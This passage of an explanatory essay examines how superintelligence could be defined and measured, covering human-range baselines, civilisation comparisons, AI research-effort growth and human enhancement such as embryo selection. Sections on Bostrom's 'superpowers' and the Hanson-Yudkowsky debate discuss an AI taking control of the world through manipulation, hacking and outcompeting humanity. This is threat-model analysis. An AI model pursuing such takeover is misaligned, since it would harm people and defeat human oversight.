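The median is at zero, so the system must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher is. If the top researcher is at 3, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, the system must be at 9. On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion would reach that level.

This settles what "twice the gap" means, but nobody can carry out the measurement, because no such population exists. The definition also gives strange results where people have a hard limit. If no possible human can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second, a calculator that can do so beats the whole imagined population and its score is infinite. Multiples of speed raise fewer problems, because anyone can check them with a clock. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, used a "superhuman coder" as productive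 as a project in which every coder was as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

Another approach sets the required margin statistically. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares a system with groups of human experts on several families of tasks. It divides the system's average lead in each family by the standard error of that lead, and suggests that this ratio should be at least 2. The paper also has other requirements for superintelligence, such as sustained self-improvement. But the ratio measures how sure one can be that a lead exists, not how large it is, so a definition that uses the phrase "greatly exceeds" also needs a minimum size for the lead. For example, if a system leads by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 10 across tasks, the standard error over 100 tasks is 1, so the ratio is 1 and the system fails.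 Over 400 tasks the standard error is 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and the system passes with the same 1-point lead.

### Is the human range too narrow?

Some researchers object to using differences between humans as a unit, even if those differences can be measured. Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein, who seem to us to be at opposite ends of a scale, would be almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. Chalmers thinks human processing is probably nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. If they are right, a system could be above Einstein by twice the gap between him and the village idiot and still be close to him compared with what is possible. A threshold set at that level would group together systems of hugely different power.

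*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined comparison class, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or resource budget. It adds that matching even an agreed human baseline wouldn't establish general ability, because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* likewise argues that there is no reason to expect the most capable systems to be good at the same things as people.

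The best reply to this objection is that no other scale is as well understood as differences between people. Psychologists have long measured these differences, and can say roughly how rare a given score is and what else it predicts. Nobody can do that for all possible minds. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse would provide a larger unit, but no test gives useful scores to both a mouse and a physicist. A threshold based on human differences can also be useful even if we learn little from it about much higher levels of intelligence, because testing whether a system has surpassed human experts only requires a scale that is accurate around their level. The objection is much stronger when the same scale is used to compare two systems that are both far beyond human experts.

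For that purpose, researchers have begun to build scales from the difficulty of tasks. One attempt is the set of rubrics by Zhou and colleagues, which have open-ended levels of demand. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates AI systems' abilities on eight dimensions from their results on a set of test questions. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and each has a range of uncertainty. The systems' profiles were similar in shape but differed in overall level, and two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored highest. The systems tended to be strongest in knowledge of facts, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight).

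On a scale like this, one system can be twice as far ahead as another without reference to people. To set a superintelligence threshold on it, someone would still have to place people on the scale and choose a margin. The choice of scale would matter too. Romero and colleagues found that the steps between levels can differ greatly in rarity, so a gap of two levels could be enormous by the AI Futures Project's measure in one ability and negligible in another.

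Genewein and colleagues favour "benchmark stitching" for following progress over time. This method combines the results of many models on many tests to place the models and tests on a common scale, even though no model has taken every test. When models reach the top of an old test, harder tests can extend the scale upwards, but someone has to keep writing them.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. This measure is based on human performance but doesn't depend on the gap between the best people and the rest, and hours are easy to understand. The AI Futures Project, which bases its forecast of automated coding on time horizons, points out that the people who timed the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who timed the shorter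 ones, so an hour may not mean the same thing across the scale. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time. The scale also stops being useful at the level a definition of superintelligence would need to measure, because any model that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, whether its lead is small or huge.

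## What it would mean to match human civilisation

People can disagree even about whether an AI system matches one person. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an early post from Katja Grace's group on Bostrom's book, points out that "human-level AI" can mean a machine that works as well as a person at any price, or one that does so for the price of hiring one. Bostrom's civilisation baseline also requires deciding how to combine the abilities of eight billion people.

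*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom sometimes treats intelligence as a single quantity, like weight, and elsewhere as the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Abilities don't add up across people the way a single quantity would. A thousand people who can't read Chinese can't read it together, but adding one person who can read it gives the group that ability.

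### Four measures

There are at least four ways to measure what humanity can do. One could count the total thinking people do, take the best answer anyone can produce, or measure what humanity produces as it is actually organised, with all its waste. One could also ask which would prevail if an AI system's goals conflicted with humanity's.

These measures can give different results for the same system. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a competent engineer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that there are roughly ten million working researchers. If each copy thinks at human speed but never stops, it works 168 hours a week, compared with perhaps 40 for a researcher. Together, the copies do the work of 4.2 million people, which is less than the researchers' total. At three times human speed, they do the work of 12.6 million and exceed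 it. Total work is the easiest measure to calculate, but it gives an hour of routine checking the same weight as an hour of Einstein's time.

On the best answer, the copies could do badly at any speed. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63.$$

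But if the solution requires an idea that this engineer can't grasp, no number of copies can solve the problem. Copies of one mind also tend to overlook the same things, so their attempts are unlikely to be independent. The world's scientists have different training and habits, so one of them may notice what the others missed.

Organised output is what the scientists actually discover in a year, given the time they lose to writing grant applications and repeating one another's failed experiments. The copies might match this output with less total work if they waste less of it. For example, when one copy learns a new technique, the company can copy the skill to all the others. But a million engineers without laboratories would discover very little in chemistry.

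The copies would probably also lose to everyone else, who control the power stations that keep the copies running. Such a contest may not depend on engineering skill, and a thousand copies of a brilliant hacker might do better. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis noted that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

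A 1999 chess game shows how far these measures can diverge. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, of whom about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best individual members could have, so its organisation added something. The team also did vastly more thinking than Kasparov, but he still won after 62 moves. The game is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions while the team had no access to his thoughts.

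### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014) summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in chapter 3 of his book. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains (Bostrom, quoted in *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but isn't necessarily faster or better at the work they can do.

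The million engineers are at most a collective superintelligence. Large numbers help with work that divides into parts, such as checking a million lines of code, but help much less when each step depends on the one before. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. She concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, except perhaps work that benefits from people having different knowledge and approaches.

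Science should be a good test of how much adding people helps, because the number of scientists has grown enormously. One commenter on Grace's post counted important advances using four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals rose by about the same factor, and he assumed the number of scientists did too. On that assumption, the total number of recognised advances hardly depended on the number of scientists. He blamed the way science is organised, since scientists can't read most of what others publish.

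Others thought earlier scientists had solved the easy problems. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the field's first experiments were so simple that many people could have done them, and that each of his own had been much harder than the last. He also asked whether anyone believed science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. His question is a good objection to the claim that the number of scientists makes no difference to progress, though it doesn't show how much difference it makes.

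If scientists are already about as productive as the problems allow, a million copies of an AI would run into the same difficulty. If bureaucracy, slow communication and long training are what hold scientists back, AI systems could avoid much of that. Yudkowsky favours the latter view, though he admits that the sociology of science is not really his field. The evidence the commenters discussed doesn't settle the question, because both explanations predict falling output per scientist.

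Quality can't always replace numbers either. Kasparov beat the World Team at one game, but he couldn't have played 5,000 separate games at the same time. A single mind of extraordinary quality, thinking at human speed, might solve the deepest problem in physics and still be unable to diagnose a million patients in a day. Much of what humanity does consists of huge numbers of people making fairly ordinary decisions in different places at once.

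Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. In his terms, a system's "direct reach" is what it can do itself, and its "indirect reach" is what it can do by first building something better. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he thinks they have the same indirect reach. For instance, a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware and copy itself. This is plausible for systems that are already far more capable than humans, but less obvious for the million engineers, who might not be able to design a better mind than their own. A test of what a system can do today measures only its direct reach.

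*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines a similar trade-off within AI research. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same computing power get more done on the tasks AI can already do. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware and human labour only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. For example, if a project has ten stages of equal length and AI finishes nine instantly while people still do the tenth, the project goes ten times as fast, and more copies of the same AI won't make it any faster.

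### Comparing research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid some of these difficulties by comparing only research. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make an equal contribution. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to the world's research as doubling the number of human researchers would. This is a version of total work weighted by usefulness, so even a million copies would not count if they produced nothing of value.

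MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The AI figure is the product of two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad multiple-choice test cost about $0.04, which they convert to a tenfold fall each year. The second trend is growth in the computing power available to run models, about 2.5-fold a year. They infer this mainly from the number of Nvidia chips in use and check it against AI companies' revenue. If developers use all these gains to run more copies, the number of copies grows 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). Improvements made after a model's initial training might raise this to 75-fold.

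The claim that AI effort is growing "600 times faster" than human effort compares annual percentage increases. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human effort grows 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller but still enormous ratio of roughly 80, because at these rates AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about 18 years.

The factor of 25 is less secure than the 4%. Cheaper answers to multiple-choice questions may not mean cheaper research, and prices can fall because of competition as well as efficiency. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a way of making models smaller that takes four times as much effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) to halve the running cost. If this held generally, a tenfold yearly gain in effective training compute would cut running costs only about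 threefold, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year. They prefer the higher figure partly because prices have fallen so quickly.

They also describe how AI might overtake humanity. It could start with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, pass the ten million human researchers, and then pass "all 8 billion living humans". At 25-fold growth a year, it would pass ten million after about 17 months and eight billion after three and a half years. At fivefold growth, their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, both would take twice as long. But AI would already be doing most of the world's research when it passed ten million. The eight billion threshold compares researcher-equivalents with everyone alive, most of whom aren't researchers, so passing it would show little about whether AI could do the other things those people do.

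Research effort also grows much faster than research output. In the web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that time. They allow for discoveries becoming harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade but produces only a little over 300 years' worth of progress, even before accounting for slow experiments and scarce equipment. A system could therefore exceed humanity's research effort by a much larger factor than it exceeds humanity's research output.

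The web edition is more cautious about timing. It says AI is fairly likely to match the best human researchers within "the coming decade or two", rather than "the coming years" as in the other edition. It adds a warning that scaling up the initial stage of training may be bringing smaller returns than before.

Others have questioned how far one can extend the trend. Growth of 25-fold a year would produce a 95-trillion-fold increase in ten years. In *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant attributed a prediction of that size to another, who replied that he had only meant to illustrate rapid exponential growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion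 before reaching its limits. Progress also might not accelerate at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the chance that it would was roughly even, and it did in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, includes one forecaster's estimate that AI assistance makes coding about twice as fast. That is roughly parity for coding, since doubling the number of programmers would at best have the same effect. The evidence behind the estimate varies widely, from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times to a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4 times. If AI makes work *u* times as fast, it adds *u* − 1 times what people do alone, and the update estimates that this contribution doubles every five months. That is about fivefold growth a year, the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario and far below 25-fold.

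### When civilisation includes the AI

Bostrom's civilisation baseline is fixed at about 2014, before the system under test existed. Using today's civilisation as the baseline creates a logical problem, because AI systems now contribute to what civilisation can do. If the system under test counts as part of civilisation, it can't do more total work than civilisation does, because its own work is included in the total. It also can't produce a better answer than civilisation's best, because its own answer would be one of civilisation's.

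The comparison must therefore be with the rest of civilisation. For total work, a system must do more than half of the world's thinking. Suppose people do 10 units of work and three AI systems do 40 each. Each system does four times as much as all people combined, and AI as a whole does twelve times as much. But none of the three exceeds the rest of civilisation, because people and the other two systems do 90 units between them. If the three merged, the merged system would pass this test easily without any gain in ability.

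Bostrom defines *superpowers* by this kind of comparison. He names six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. In Grace's summary, an AI has a superpower in one of these areas only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Rivals can raise this baseline. A system that could break into any computer network of 2014 would have no superpower in hacking if other AI systems had since made the networks secure.

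The rest of civilisation is harder to define when it relies on the system. If half the world's engineers work with its help, one has to decide who gets the credit for their designs. For superpowers, it makes sense to count only what the engineers could do without the system, because it might stop helping them in a conflict. For total work, one could try to divide the credit, as the measure of research effort does.

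### Can one project match the rest of the world?

Hanson has long doubted that a single project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. He thinks intelligence consists of being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made tools, so it can't be improved all in one place. The rest of the world is working on the same tools and selling its improvements. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, the project's competitors benefit too. If the project keeps its discoveries secret, it loses income that could have helped it grow.

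Hanson accepts that AI could bring very fast growth. According to Yudkowsky, he has predicted that the world economy could come to double every one to twelve months. But he disputes the idea of one system getting far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that civilisation is a weaker opponent than its size suggests. A naive estimate of its computing power multiplies seven billion people by the number of connections in a brain and their firing rate, which gives about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists aren't working on the problem in question. Those working on it spend years in training, stop work in the evening, and can share ideas only through speech and writing. John von Neumann, one of the great twentieth-century mathematicians, had a brain not visibly much larger than average, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second,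 used perfectly, should achieve at least as much as seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact. Humanity plainly achieves far less. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what people actually devote to the relevant problems.

This is a reasonable argument about a single problem, such as designing better AI. It is much weaker as an argument about prevailing against everyone, because people could turn to the problem once they saw a threat, and they have many resources besides scientists. In line with Hanson's way of arguing, Yudkowsky also asks why an AI wouldn't have to spend most of its time supporting itself, as humanity does. He answers that it could earn money with a small part of its computing power. Other AI systems might compete for the same jobs and drive down the pay, and he responds by assuming that one AI is already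 well ahead. But he and Hanson disagree about whether one AI could get that far ahead.

His other reply concerns how quickly improvements spread. The country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling ahead, because others can import what it has learned. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind the improvements. AI projects will resemble countries if they can easily exchange improvements, and species if their designs are too different or their owners too secretive. Yudkowsky leaned towards the species comparison, mainly because he expected self-improvement to produce gains so quickly that a lead of a few days could become decisive. He conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods, which had made him take Hanson's picture more seriously.

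*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also objects to Hanson's use of past growth to predict future growth. It argues that a trend doesn't explain why growth should continue in the same way, and that a prediction is more reliable if it starts from causes. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Hanson's point about competitors, which is about causes.

Even if Hanson is right, people could fall far behind AI as a whole. Yudkowsky points out that AI systems could pass improvements to one another much more easily than to human brains. As in the example of the three systems, no single system would be able to outdo the rest of the world, but people would do only a small part of the work.

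### Claims about "all humans combined"

Some leaders of AI companies make predictions about the whole of humanity without saying what they would measure. In March 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on X that by 2029 AI would probably be "smarter than all humans combined". At Davos in January 2026 he moved the date to 2030 or 2031. The prediction could be about total work, since "combined" suggests adding up people's thinking, or about the best answer, since "smarter" suggests quality. Musk also spoke of "AI" in general, so the prediction could come true even if every individual system remained well below the civilisation baseline.

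Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a more specific description, "a country of geniuses in a data center", which MacAskill and Moorhouse quote. In the 2024 essay that made the phrase famous, he imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This combines Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Two million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as 20 million people, twice the number of the world's researchers, and at a higher standard. Even at 100 times human speed, they would do the work of 200 million geniuses, which is still less total work than eight billion people do. Amodei's picture therefore implies that AI would exceed humanity in research, but not necessarily in everything else.

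In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than "all human intelligence today", which sets the human baseline at 2005. He estimated human ability from the brain's operations per second, a method that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces to him, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg. He allowed 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second for each brain and rounded the population up to ten billion, which gives 10<sup>26</sup>. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. At that price, if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would get a billion times as much.

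Kurzweil's claim is therefore about total work, and it uses computing power as a proxy for thinking. It starts from the same 10<sup>26</sup> that Yudkowsky considered a poor guide to what civilisation can do. If Yudkowsky is right, machines with good enough software could match humanity's achievements with far less computing power than that, while machines with bad software might fail even with a billion times that amount.

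Fixing the baseline at 2005 makes little difference to Kurzweil's measure. The world will probably have nearly 50% more people in 2045 than in 2005, and using the later population would reduce his factor of a billion to about 700 million. The date matters more for organised output, because people can achieve more even if their numbers and brains don't grow.

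## How enhancement and better institutions move the baselines

Human ability can change within a generation, but different causes affect different people. Removing lead from petrol helps nearly every child a little. A fertility treatment that few can afford might produce one exceptional scientist and leave the average unchanged. A better way of running research can raise what humanity achieves without making anyone cleverer. Each cause may therefore move the baseline for the typical person, the best person or civilisation, and some take decades to do so.

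### Test scores that rose and then fell

Most of the evidence about typical people comes from IQ tests, which have a moving baseline. For each new edition, publishers test a fresh sample of people and set the average score to 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Researchers therefore have to compare performance on old and new editions to detect a change. James Flynn did this for the United States in 1984 and found that average performance had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978.

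This rise is called the *Flynn effect*. *SRG 4*, a 2014 post from Katja Grace's reading group, puts it at about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found nearly the same rate, 2.8 points a decade. Scores rose faster on tests of abstract reasoning (4.1 points a decade) than on tests of learned knowledge (2.1).

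At a gain of 2.8 IQ points a decade, the average adult of a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, close to the usual cut-off for an intellectual disability. But those adults ran farms, railways and governments. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people abstract classification of the kind that raises test scores. The typical-person baseline has therefore risen a lot for test puzzles, and probably much less for most other things.

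Scores have since fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that among Norwegian men who took the same kind of test for military service, scores rose until those born in the mid-1970s and then declined. Scores rose and fell in the same way among brothers, which rules out changes in which families were having children as the explanation. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied about 394,000 adults tested between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning and in number and letter series, but rose in mentally rotating shapes. This evidence is weaker than Norway's because the Americans were volunteers on a website, and the kind of person who volunteered may have changed.

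Some causes of the rise can only work once. A commenter on *SRG 4* estimated that falling lead exposure raised American teenagers' scores by about 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, as their average blood lead level fell from about 10 micrograms per decilitre to 2. The later fall to 1 made little difference. Another commenter put the gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 points, but people who already get enough iodine gain nothing. Bostrom therefore expected steeply diminishing returns from public health and diet.

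Schooling has a larger effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by 1 to 5 points. The estimate depended on whether the studies compared people with similar earlier scores, people on either side of a change in the school-leaving age, or children just old enough or just too young to start school. Adults worldwide had about five more years of schooling in 2010 than in 1950. If the gains from each year add up, which the studies don't establish, IQ would have risen by 5 to 25 points over those 60 years.

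More schooling mostly raises the typical-person baseline, since leading researchers already have about 20 years of education. But schools can also identify talented people who would otherwise never have become researchers. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad and found that those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than equally high scorers from rich ones. Giving such people the same opportunities would raise the civilisation baseline, and sometimes the best-person baseline too.

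### Drugs and brain implants

Drugs are potentially the fastest kind of enhancement because they could act on adults who are already working, but their known effects are small. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people a placebo and three stimulants on different days and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit a weight limit. On the stimulants, people spent longer and tried more combinations but did no better. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, so the drugs would do little to raise the best-person baseline.

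Grace reported in *SRG 4* that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a cheap food supplement, added 3 IQ points in normal people. A 2023 trial by Julian Sandkühler and colleagues gave 123 people creatine for six weeks and a placebo for six weeks. The estimated gains were about 1 point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test, and neither was statistically significant. A gain of 1 point for everybody would still equal about four years of the Flynn effect.

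Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Bostrom doubted that they would lead to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, his reasons were that surgery is risky, that eyes, ears and hands are hard to improve on as channels for information, and that the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. One brain also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

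Brain implants have so far brought large gains to people who had lost an ability, but they haven't taken anyone above the typical healthy adult. Early in 2026, Neuralink reported that its trials included 21 people with severe paralysis, who use the implant to control computers. In a 2024 study, Nicholas Card and colleagues enabled a man who had lost intelligible speech to produce about 32 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with 97.5% accuracy. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

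Memory implants are one exception. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity patterns in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, and played them back to the same patients during memory tasks. Performance improved by about 35%. The patients already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the result may not carry over to healthy people.

### Choosing embryos

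In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can test their DNA before transferring one to the womb. For a trait like intelligence, a company adds up the tiny estimated effects of many genetic variants into a *polygenic score*. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over a random embryo depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score distinguishes between siblings:

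$$\text{Gain}=E_n\times 15\times\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

Here *R*² is the share of IQ variance in the population that the score explains through the child's own genes. It is halved because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people. *E<sub>n</sub>* is the expected gap, in standard deviations, between the best of *n* embryos and their average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

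*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and assumed that a couple's embryos would differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Under that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points. This requires a genetic score that explains half of all IQ differences, which no score did in 2014 or does now.

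| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 50% (the 2014 assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The first two rows correspond to figures in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis. It puts the accuracy of the scores then available at 4.9% and the maximum such scores could ever reach at 14%, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. A person's result typically changes by more than that, 8 points, when they retake a test a month later.

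The 14% ceiling may be too low because it comes from short tests of intelligence, whose errors make any predictor look less accurate. A more recent commercial score explains about 16% of the differences on a short reasoning test among unrelated people, and more after correcting for the test's errors. The score keeps most of its predictive power when comparing siblings. But outsiders can't fully check it because how it was built is a trade secret.

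Accuracy among siblings matters because a score can reflect advantages of family background as well as genes, and embryos from one couple share a background. According to Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, a score for years of education explained about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a 2019 study of embryo selection in which the top-scoring embryo would be about 3 IQ points above the couple's average. The researchers also applied a height score to 28 families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was below the family's average height in five. The families had about ten children each, so guessing would have found the tallest in about three. The score did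 better than guessing, but parents relying on it would often have been disappointed.

Nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of anyone chosen as an embryo using polygenic scores. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, dates the first birth after selection on several such scores to mid-2020, so that child is now six. The analysis also estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would add about 3 IQ points. The gain falls to 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another after accounting for the number of eggs the patients produced, failed implantations and miscarriages.

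Companies began selling intelligence predictions for embryos more openly in 2025. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* covers the launches by Nucleus, which offered predictions of IQ, height and handedness, and Herasight, which claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that in November 2026 Nucleus advertised a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the difference between the lowest and highest, the gain over a random embryo is half that, about 7 points.

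The American Society for Reproductive Medicine declared in December 2025 that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic screening, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Porneso thinks that selection needs at least five embryos and suits couples who can produce ten or more, which excludes many infertile couples. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus Genomics had overstated the accuracy of its embryo screening, including for IQ, and the company said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Sales have continued, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* described the company's intelligence predictions in December 2026.

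Low use of IVF may limit embryo selection more than public attitudes do. In a survey of 1,467 Americans described by Dolan (2026) in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. But IVF accounts for only about one US birth in 40, so if every IVF newborn gained 6 IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by 0.15 points. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, use is unlikely ever to exceed about 10% of the population. At that level, the average would rise by 0.6 points, equal to two years of the Flynn effect. Embryo selection therefore hardly moves the typical-person baseline.

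### Repeated selection and gene editing

Repeated selection could produce much larger changes. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. The embryos don't have to grow into adults between rounds, so Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for each round. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points, with diminishing returns.

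The main technical obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. The final embryos would also be less closely related to the parents than ordinary children are. A genetic score based on today's population might fail for people far outside that population's range. Porneso similarly warns that a score based on the education of women in the sixteenth century would predict nothing about education today.

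Parents could instead repeat ordinary selection in each generation, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that large effects could build up this way. But the sceptical analysis cites some studies which found that genetic variants associated with higher scores in children seem to have the opposite effect when their parents carry them. If this effect were real, part of the gain might reverse in the next generation. According to the analysis, it is more likely that researchers don't yet understand what the scores measure.

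Gene editing, unlike embryo selection, would not be limited to the embryos a couple happened to produce. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. To raise intelligence, they would need to make a great many edits, each with a tiny effect. They would also need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, not just which ones predict them. Porneso notes that most of the variants in polygenic scores have no known biological function.

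### The 25-year delay

All the genetic methods are delayed by the time children take to grow up, which better laboratory work can't shorten. A child from an embryo chosen today will be born in 2027 and could join the research workforce at about 25, in 2052. Twenty-five is fairly early, since many scientists finish a doctorate at around 30. Bostrom also pointed out that the time people take to mature limits how fast genetic enhancement can go.

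The effect would then spread slowly through the workforce. Suppose every child born from 2027 onwards gained 6 points, and research careers lasted 40 years. From 2052, these newcomers would replace a fortieth of the workforce each year, raising the average among researchers by 0.15 points a year. The average would be 1.5 points higher by 2062 and would reach the full 6-point gain only in 2092.

Repeated selection would take longer to begin but have a bigger effect. If the 2033 forecast is right and repeated selection starts then, five rounds of six months would end in 2035 or 2036, and the first children could be doing research in about 2061. This assumes no one waits to see whether the first children born from such cells grow up healthy.

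### A gain for a few

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes families already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. If the advantage is real, it could raise the best-person baseline while barely affecting the typical one, depending on how large it is and who receives it.

Imagine 100 million people whose abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows how the average and the highest score change when different groups improve.

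| Who gains | Rise in the average | Rise in the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 6 points | 6 | 6 |
| A random 1% gain 6 points | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| A random 1% gain 30 points | 0.3 | 17 |
| The top 1% gain 6 points | 0.06 | 6 |

A small gain for a random few changes neither figure much, because the most able person is probably not among them. A gain of 30 points, perhaps from repeated selection, is different. It would put the best of the enhanced million well above everyone else, though the average would rise by only a third of a point. (Nobody knows whether ability follows a normal curve so far from the average, so the 17 is only a rough guide.)

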